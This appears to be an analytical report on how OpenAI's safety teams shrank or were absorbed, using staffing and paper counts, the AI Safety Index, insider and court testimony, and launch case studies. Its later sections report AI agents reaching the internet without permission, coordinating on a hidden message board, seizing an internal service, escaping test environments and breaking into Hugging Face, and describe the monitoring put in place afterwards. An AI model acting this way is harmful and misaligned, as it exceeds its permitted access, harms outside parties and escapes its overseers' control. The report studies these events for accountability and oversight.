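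OpenAI described some of its later commitments in its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. OpenAI's non-profit foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to two areas, health and "AI resilience", and promised in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion of it within a year. OpenAI did not say how much would go to each area, so this pledge could also mean very different amounts for each. The company separately committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers that the UK AI Security Institute created. That sum is tiny for OpenAI, but it is definite, and it goes to researchers whom OpenAI's managers cannot reassign to a product launch.

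### How many people

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff had left. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained in August 2024, a loss of 47%. Goldman named eight of the people who had left, besides Sutskever and Leike, so outsiders can check much of the estimate, but not whom Kokotajlo included in the original 30. Kokotajlo also said that some of Superalignment's remaining members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

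The figure grew as other writers repeated it. In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (October 2024), Meyer wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had gone. Obsolete's *End of an Era* cited Fortune for the claim that more than half of the AGI safety staff had left. Both claims seem to come from Kokotajlo, whose numbers come to slightly less than half and exclude people working on the safety of existing products.

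OpenAI was also growing quickly. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that it had 770 employees late in 2023, and Obsolete reported that it had 1,700 by October 2024. On these figures, AGI safety staff fell from about 4% of the company to about 1%. If none of them had left, their share would still have fallen to under 2%, so growth explains more of the drop than resignations do.

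A falling share of staff is weak evidence of neglect, because a company that hires hundreds of salespeople will have a smaller proportion of safety researchers even if it keeps every one of them. The research group Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's vacancies over a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's, though it warned that vacancies show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it employs. The departure rate is more useful, but we would need the rate for OpenAI's other researchers over the same months to know how unusual 47% was.

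Later data are worse. Zeki's ratios of hires to departures for 2025 do not separate safety staff from other employees. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a column published in March 2026, gave what it called a rough estimate of safety staffing. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short second-hand summary, gives Olson's count as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Roughly 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

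Mentat points out that nobody has defined a "safety" role for this count. The 200 people at OpenAI presumably include many who protect current products, whereas Kokotajlo's 16 worked on future systems. Putting the two numbers in one series would make it look as if OpenAI's safety staff had grown twelvefold in less than two years.

In its spring 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked on each safety team, and asked them to distinguish immediate product safety from research on future problems. Only Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, gave a number, reporting more than ten people working on product safety. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects under Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese, including Preparedness, but didn't give their sizes. Anthropic and Meta also named teams without numbers. These companies may not want competitors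 to know whom they could recruit, but a list of team names can stay the same while most of the people leave.

### How many papers

Researchers can count publications without a company's help. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) covers 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it appeared on the company's website or if its first author gave the company as an affiliation. The count therefore excludes unpublished research and anything a company shared in another form, such as a blog post.

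The Future of Life Institute has a more recent count. It took a list of papers that Zach Stein-Perlman had compiled up to July 2025 for the website AI Lab Watch, and added newer ones up to the end of May 2026. The list covers work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, and excludes capabilities research.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
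|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The institute found no papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Its definition is narrow enough to exclude DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, which included safety results.

Surprisingly, OpenAI published six times as many safety papers in 2024, when it closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness, as in 2023. Some of the 2024 papers probably reported work Superalignment did before it closed, because research takes months to publish. That explanation is less convincing for 2025 and 2026, when OpenAI still published roughly one paper a month. Safety research at OpenAI clearly continued after the team closed, but the figures do not show whether it moved closer to current products or what the researchers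 could have done with more compute.

The decline in Google DeepMind's safety papers from 2023 to 2025 may mostly reflect a drop in its publishing overall. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some evidence that public AI research fell in general between 2023 and 2024, and particularly steeply at Google DeepMind.

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures safety as a share of all publications, using a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share seemed to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic. A reader then pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program had not searched, so the opening of that site may explain much of the apparent decline.

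Another reader raised a problem that is harder to fix, which is that companies rarely publish research that makes their main models more capable, so the total omits most of the work that safety research competes with. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of work on the natural sciences, which lowers its safety share without taking resources from its safety researchers. Finke had warned from the start that the measurement, though accurate, might have little to do with the question people care about.

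Companies also keep some safety research private. They may fear helping competitors or people who want to get around a safeguard, but their reasons can be less respectable. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about AGI risks, and said communications and lobbying staff had growing influence. Meyer reported that Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, also complained about tighter limits on publishing. If companies hold back alarming results more often than reassuring ones, a count of papers will understate the work and give a misleading impression of its findings.

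### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They gave each company a letter grade in each area against fixed standards, so every company could have done well. They decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas. The evidence was mostly public documents, plus a survey that five companies answered.

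The table lists the results next to the previous summer's scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). A score of 4 is an A and 2 is a C. "Existential safety" is the area closest to the work of a long-term risk team.

| Company | Score, 2025 | Score, 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
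| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F |

The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in its text, but the company's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for that grade. Small differences like this mean little, because the indicators and the panel have changed slightly between editions.

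OpenAI's score rose over a year in which it closed Mission Alignment and left Preparedness without a head for months. Neither event necessarily affects the grade, since none of the 37 indicators measures the number of safety staff or their compute. The existential safety grade depends on a company's published strategy, its monitoring of models used internally, its published research and its support for outside researchers. A company could improve on all of these while merging its risk teams. The reviewers did give Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a little credit for having dedicated safety teams, and the institute urged xAI to build one. The reviewers saw evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's July reorganisation could not affect the result.

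Two indicators are questionable. One credits companies for answering the institute's own survey. The other credits them for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and controllable. A company could take safety seriously and still reject that policy. These are two of ten indicators in one of the six areas, so their effect is probably small, but it can't be calculated because reviewers are free to choose the weights.

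The institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies tell it and often cannot distinguish secrecy from bad practice, particularly with the Chinese developers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely a model behaves in use. Goldman reported in 2024 that Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, considered AI's supposed threat to humanity overhyped. They would presumably object to an index that bases a sixth of the overall score on that threat.

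### Work that is hard to classify

All of these counts require somebody to decide what is safety work, which is often unclear. OpenAI told the institute that it monitors its internal coding agents with an advanced reasoning model, at its highest effort setting, which reads their full conversations and reasoning. This must take a lot of compute. The monitor could catch a model pursuing the wrong aims, but it also protects the company from ordinary faults in its own tools. If OpenAI counted it towards a compute pledge, the total could look generous while researchers studying future systems still had to ask for chips.

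Long-term safety research can be miscounted as product work. Goldman noted that AGI safety researchers had devised some of the most effective ways to control today's models, so an accountant could reasonably record their research as product development. Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", but that category could include almost anything.

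Reorganisations make classification harder. After OpenAI reassigned Superalignment's 25 or so remaining members, a count by team name would have excluded them even if they all continued the same experiments, and a count by job title could still have included them even if they had all stopped that work.

Resources also differ from influence, since three people with the power to stop a release would need very little compute. At OpenAI, influence may have determined how much compute the Superalignment team got. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough standing to win an argument over the team's compute, and that he took no part in running the team after November 2023.

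## What insiders say about the causes

People who worked in or near these teams have given their own explanations for why the teams shrank, in farewell posts, internal emails, press interviews and, in May 2026, sworn testimony. They cite scarce compute, launch deadlines, the loss of a patron, limits on publishing and a wish for independence, often in combination. Executives and some researchers have defended the changes, mostly by arguing that safety work belongs close to the models.

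### Jan Leike: compute and priorities

Jan Leike explained his resignation from OpenAI in a series of public posts on 17 May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for a long time, until they reached a breaking point. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute.

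Compute was only part of Leike's complaint, though people tend to remember it as the main point. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security and monitoring as well as alignment, so more compute for Superalignment alone would probably not have satisfied him. He still seemed to think OpenAI could be fixed, since he told the remaining employees he believed they could "ship" the cultural change it needed.

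### Launch deadlines

The best evidence about deadlines comes from emails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives in 2026, months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), executives told them the tests had to be done as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

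The employees wrote these emails before anyone knew how the tests would turn out, so hindsight cannot have influenced them. But reporters learned of them only after a disaster. Large companies produce many internal warnings, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many others it acted on or ignored without harm. The emails are also about how OpenAI ran its tests, and executives in a hurry might have given a separate risk team the same answer.

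Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports on a lawsuit by a former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank. He alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns.

### A patron at odds with the chief executive

Ilya Sutskever, who led Superalignment with Leike, resigned the same week but sounded much happier, writing that he was confident the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Judging by their farewells, the team's leaders appeared to disagree about the company.

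Two years later Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board that Sam Altman showed what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the board voted to do so in November 2023.

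These statements do not strictly contradict each other, because Sutskever could have distrusted Altman and still trusted his colleagues to build something safe. But the testimony shows that a polite farewell can leave out a departing employee's doubts about leadership.

When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, Sutskever, the team's most powerful supporter, had already been thinking for at least eight months about removing Altman as chief executive. Sutskever had a seat on the board, but his relationship with Altman mattered most to the team's budget, and it was already bad, at least on his side. This might explain why one of Kahn's sources thought the compute shortage had existed from the start. It is far from proof, since Altman may not have known what Sutskever was thinking, and other executives turned down the team's requests.

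### Miles Brundage: publishing and independence

Miles Brundage did not present his October 2024 departure from OpenAI as a protest, though it is often listed as one alongside Leike's. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he called advising the company's executives and board "essentially my dream job" and gave three connected reasons for leaving, which he said were hard to rank.

One reason he gave was that he wanted more time and freedom to publish. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could not write about everything he thought important. He considered some restrictions reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but he said the restrictions had "become too much".

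He also wanted to be less biased, and for others to see him that way. Working with colleagues every day makes it hard to judge their company impartially, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake.

Finally, he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do to be ready for AGI, and he thought he could do more from outside to prepare the rest of the world.

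Some readers took that last reason as a polite way of saying the executives had stopped listening. They may be right, and Brundage's public comments about OpenAI have been harsher since he left. But the post can also be taken at face value. In it, he encouraged people to work at OpenAI, particularly on safety and security, and praised its growing investment in safety culture and processes. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He said that whether they were on track to be ready in time was a separate question.

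Brundage thought policy research was better done outside a company more often than safety and security research was. If he was right, closing the AGI Readiness team hurt the team's public policy work less than its work on OpenAI's own readiness. An outsider can study regulation from published material, but can't easily find out whether a company is prepared for its next model. Brundage himself expected to lose access to some information about the newest systems.

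He was also arranging to move some of the team's projects to Joshua Achiam's new Mission Alignment team. OpenAI closed that team too, about 16 months later, so any of those projects still running had to move again.

### Rosie Campbell: nowhere to continue the work

Rosie Campbell worked closely with Brundage on AGI Readiness and left about a month after him. In a farewell message, she said that after he left and the team ended, she believed she could pursue OpenAI's mission more effectively elsewhere. She could not see a place inside the company to continue her kind of work.

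She had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, rules for AI agents, and whether AI systems could be conscious. She was grateful that OpenAI had supported what she called "neglected, slightly weird" policy research. But some of the past year's changes had unsettled her, as had the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture. She asked colleagues to consider seriously that OpenAI's approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems.

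Brundage chose to leave, and OpenAI then split up his team. The end of the team was one of Campbell's reasons for leaving, so her account is better evidence that absorption can itself drive people out, even when the company offers them other jobs. She left because she could not find a job doing the work she cared about. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, that rewards for launches draw people away from foresight, does not explain her case very well, since she did not move to launch work.

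### What witnesses said under oath

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. His lawyers called Campbell to testify on 7 May 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her time there. She also said it would be difficult to achieve the mission without the work its long-term safety teams had done.

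The Business Insider article *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports her most useful new fact, that about half of her team left OpenAI instead of taking another job there. They took their knowledge of the company's plans with them, and those who stayed may or may not have kept working on the same questions. When a company says that it has distributed a team among other groups, outsiders tend to assume that most of the people are still there.

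Under cross-examination, Campbell explained that she had signed the November 2023 letter calling for Altman's return because she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She also said that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. These answers did not help the side that had called her, which makes the rest of her testimony more credible.

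Campbell disagreed with OpenAI about compute. When asked whether developing AI required huge amounts of it, she accepted that commercial products did but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Altman, testifying five days later, argued that becoming a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Each may be right about a different kind of work. Campbell's team wrote policy and needed few chips, while Superalignment trained models and could hardly have run its larger experiments without money from products. A team like Superalignment depends on the company's commercial success but also competes with its products for chips.

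Two other witnesses described a safety review that Altman had allegedly tried to avoid. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports Mira Murati's testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Tasha McCauley, a former director who voted to fire Altman, gave a similar account and named the model as GPT-4 Turbo. McCauley may have learned of this from Murati or another executive, so the two accounts may not be independent. Neither witness was explaining why a team closed, but if Murati's account is right, the review board's power depended partly on the chief executive's honesty about when its rules applied.

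Court testimony has some advantages over press interviews because the witnesses gave their names, risked prosecution for lying, and had to answer questions from the other side. But they could discuss only what the lawyers asked about, and both sides chose questions that made the other look careless. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for challenging Musk's plans over AI safety. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also limited the subject, telling the lawyers, according to ABC News, that "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

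The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not settle why the safety teams closed or whether closing them was wise. Press accounts of the testimony can also contain mistakes. The Mendocino Voice, for example, reported that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband Superalignment, but the team had closed in May 2024.

### The defence of the changes

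Brockman and Altman replied to Leike in a joint message the day after his posts. They said nobody could imagine every future scenario, so OpenAI needed a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They promised to keep doing safety research on different timescales and said it would be acceptable for safety standards to delay a release.

This argument supports embedding as well as defending OpenAI. If developers learn about dangers mainly by building and testing models, a safety researcher who is not present for that work will learn more slowly. Mark Chen reasoned similarly in July 2026 when he said that safety staff should have an earlier role in decisions about models. Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, also thinks that putting safety methods into use is harder than working out what to do. His view deserves some extra weight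 because his team still exists, so he is not defending its closure.

TNW's journalist criticised OpenAI's split of Preparedness but noted in its favour that many security departments have moved their analysts next to the engineers and considered it an improvement. Under the old structure, however, regulators, reporters and employees knew which team was responsible for a judgement and could hold it to account. Three subject leaders may assess a model just as well without anyone clearly having to answer for the overall result.

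David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, objects to the reasoning behind the feedback loop. He resigned around the start of October 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company's culture was broken, that its reliance on trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which also quotes the essay. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants.

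The two sides disagree about whether the first serious failures will be small enough to learn from. If they are, safety staff should sit where they can see failures early and fix them. If a first failure could be catastrophic, somebody has to study it before it happens, and a product group has little reason to fund that work. OpenAI survived the attack on Hugging Face and changed its procedures afterwards, which supports Brockman and Altman. But the attack was much more serious than anything OpenAI's agents had been known to do before, which fits Robinson's argument.

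Altman gave a less formal explanation of why safety researchers leave when he told The New Yorker that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of traditional AI safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* called the remark the most telling so far. Altman could mean that the departures reflect a difference of outlook and are weak evidence of how safe OpenAI's models are, which may be true of some of them. But a chief executive's outlook affects whom the company promotes, which projects it funds and who has a patron, so a poor fit with him could cause a team to decline even if nobody decides to weaken it.

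### Whether it is safe to object

In his farewell to colleagues, Brundage said people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns. He was a senior adviser with more than six years at OpenAI and an audience of executives and directors, so the downsides may have been smaller for him than for a new researcher.

The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026 told NPR that the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. They also said that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this and defends its decision in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the three allegedly mishandled.

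Fear could spread even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing them, because their colleagues may not know the grounds either. This matters more for embedded staff than for a separate team, because a researcher surrounded by people working towards a launch has to object alone, to a manager who wants it to go ahead.

### Reasons that a different organisation chart would not remove

Some people leave for reasons unrelated to where their team sits. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said both companies were "gambling with our lives". He told NPR (*Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, 2026) that AI systems were improving quickly and nobody yet knew how to control them safely. He blamed the race between companies, which would continue even if each had a large, independent risk team.

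*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) likewise found that researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. Anthropic had not closed a comparable risk team, so a safety researcher's resignation is not a reliable sign that a team is losing influence.

Distrust of leadership is a separate reason for leaving. One former OpenAI employee wrote in an online discussion that untrustworthy leadership had been a significant factor in their departure, but bad safety policies had not. Giving a risk team more compute or a better reporting line would do little to keep someone who doesn't trust leadership to keep its promises.

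### Interviews with ethics staff

Academic researchers have interviewed people in similar jobs more systematically. Their studies mostly concern the ethics of existing products, so they are only indirect evidence about long-term risk teams. But they include many people who were still in their jobs when interviewed.

In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd used interviews to study "ethics owners", their term for the staff whom Silicon Valley companies had made responsible for ethics. Ethics owners had to coordinate work across many departments they did not control. Their colleagues tended to believe that clever engineers could sort out ethics for themselves, that most problems had a technical solution, and that a company could do only what the market allowed. An ethics owner who wanted a product team to change its plans therefore had to persuade the team, largely in its own terms.

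In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Their companies often acted only after bad publicity or other outside pressure, and much of the responsible AI work depended on individuals who took it on without formal credit. The practitioners hoped the work would become a normal part of product development and count in performance reviews.

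Ali and colleagues interviewed about 25 technology workers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) and found three main obstacles to ethics work. The workers struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around launches. The value of their work was hard to measure, and managers rewarded what they could measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the workers relied on. Workers who raised a problem therefore took a personal risk, particularly if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

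Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict the first two obstacles. The third is mostly missing from the resignation statements. If a risk researcher's influence depends on who trusts them and on knowing whom to ask, each reorganisation reduces it, even when it moves the researcher closer to the models. A company could make three sensible changes in three years and leave its risk staff with less influence than if it had kept any one of the arrangements.

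None of these samples is large or random, and people who agree to discuss ethics at work may be more frustrated than their colleagues. But different researchers found similar problems at many companies, so Altman's management, or one group of unhappy safety researchers, is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

Public testimony overrepresents people who left and were willing to explain why. Some had taken jobs at competitors or in advocacy by the time they spoke, which gave them a reason to describe OpenAI harshly. People who stay have the opposite incentive, because they hold shares, want to be promoted and have to work with the managers they would criticise.

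Some former employees have also kept quiet for financial reasons. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The practice went back to at least 2019 and became public after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI then dropped the threat and released most former employees from the terms. Friendly or silent departures before May 2024 are therefore poor evidence that people were satisfied. Ordinary confidentiality duties still apply, and legal protection for whistleblowers covers only some disclosures.

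When two newspapers each cite several anonymous insiders, some may be the same people, and readers cannot check. Anonymous accounts are stronger evidence when they agree on something specific, as Kahn's sources did about compute, than when they share a vaguer complaint, such as that the culture has got worse.

Roughly half of the AGI Readiness team took other jobs at OpenAI, as did some of Superalignment's researchers. They have said little about being absorbed, though they know whether they kept working on the same problems, whether the engineers around them listened, and whether they changed a model before its release. Their accounts would be better evidence about embedding than more resignation letters, but they also have the most to lose by giving them.

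## What happened when risk judgements met launch schedules

Insiders' explanations are easier to judge when compared with dated decisions. In a few cases since 2024, acting on a risk judgement would have delayed OpenAI or Anthropic or cost them money, and there is enough public information to work out roughly who had to decide and what they decided.

### GPT-4o and the nine days of testing

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024. Meyer reported, citing sources familiar with the situation, that staff had nine days to test its safety before the launch. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began on 14 May.

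OpenAI told The Washington Post in July 2024 that it had not cut corners on the tests, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that one week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been squeezed.

Preparedness, a separate unit with its own head and a published framework, was responsible for the testing. It had much of what structural separation is supposed to provide, but it did not set the launch date. Under the first version of the framework, the chief executive or a chosen deputy made the final decision, and the board could reverse it.

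Nine days may have been enough to test GPT-4o. Many tests run automatically within hours, and the model was not far ahead of those OpenAI was already selling, so a dangerous surprise was fairly unlikely. The Journal reported, however, that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In its published assessment from August 2024, OpenAI rated persuasion a medium risk, and its framework permitted the release of medium-risk models.

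It is harder to know whether a bad result on the eighth day would have delayed the launch, because the early results were apparently good enough to go ahead.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI staff had already seen signs of trouble three times, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

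Around 26 May, an internal team that OpenAI does not name saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another. On 27 June a security tool set off an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and repaired the weaknesses they had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to the break-in began the next day.

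OpenAI wrote that, at the time of these repairs, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the message board or its significance. Yet responders had found the board more than a week before the repairs, and another team had found it nearly six weeks before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the episode as a failure to act as well as to notice. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

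Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI then took a week to learn of the attack. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an unknown attacker, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

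It is unclear who was responsible for watching OpenAI's internal models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. The monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Security staff watched the network and researchers ran the tests, but nobody seems to have been responsible for working out what the agents were trying to do across all of these runs.

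The responders found the security hole, closed it and restored the service, roughly as security staff would after a human intrusion. An alignment researcher might also have asked why the agents were cooperating and whether they would look for another hole. OpenAI similarly wrote that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams.

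This failure happened under the older structure. On 27 June, Preparedness was by all accounts still intact, and OpenAI had not yet put the safety teams under Mia Glaese. So the July merger cannot explain the decision to let the test continue, and having a dedicated risk team did not prevent it. It is unclear whether anyone in Preparedness heard about the alert. The team that saw the message board in May must have been close to the work, so being near the models wasn't enough to prevent the failure either.

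Launch pressure may have contributed, since executives had already told worried employees that tests had to be quick. GPT-5.6, one of the two models in the attack, came out that month. But the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch depended on it. The on-call staff may simply have thought the problem was minor and contained.

OpenAI has since centralised its response. It is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan. The procedure will define what staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause an activity or approve its return. The company also expanded its automated monitoring, which should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI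 expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

Under the new rule, the staff on call need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they apparently needed a reason to stop one. This change could matter more than where the safety teams sit, because an engineer who stops an expensive run on a false alarm can now cite the rule. Its effect depends on whether managers still accept the cost of false alarms once memory of the attack fades.

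OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company worked this out after the attack, when it knew what to look for. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. But OpenAI had asked them to study only 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the decisions made in May and June.

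### The Astra slowdown

The company's next major risk judgement went the other way. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra, a model in development, and it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* the next day. A model is Critical in this area if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

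People often speak of a single pause, but OpenAI stopped several things for different lengths of time.

| What OpenAI held back | From | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After the Hugging Face attack, in July | Two weeks later |
| Astra work that did not meet new security rules | 7 August | Each piece of work met the rules |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Before 18 August | 28 August |
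| Astra's release | No public launch date to count from | Early September |

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and said that Astra's safeguards were now good enough for release. The model's safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), is dated 3 September. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described the release the next day. Astra came out about four weeks after OpenAI first raised the possibility of a Critical rating. Those four weeks were roughly a quarter of the 110 days between major releases in 2024, and a larger share of today's shorter cycle.

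The rating accounts for only part of the delay, some of which began earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that, according to Sam Altman, the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A spokesperson later told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI had then taken extra time to make sure Astra was safe.

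OpenAI has not said who made the decision. Its 7 August announcement says only that the results "led us to conclude" that the rating was possible. Executives have the final say under the framework, so Altman or one of his colleagues presumably made the formal decision. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the pause to reporters, which suggests that research leaders were closely involved. It is not publicly known what the specialists recommended or whether anyone argued against them.

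*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. The pause came after OpenAI had merged safety into research, and soon after it had divided Preparedness's work by subject, which suggests that absorption does not always end restraint. OpenAI also acted before it was sure of the rating, when it could have spent another month running tests and called the result inconclusive. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, who wrote that he was proud it was "erring on the side of caution".

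The new structure was only part of the reason OpenAI heeded the Critical rating, though. The framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, under a rule OpenAI wrote long before the merger. The company had also just suffered the most embarrassing incident in its history. Constantin noted that its agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, so ignoring a Critical rating in August would have been reckless even for a company that cared only about its reputation.

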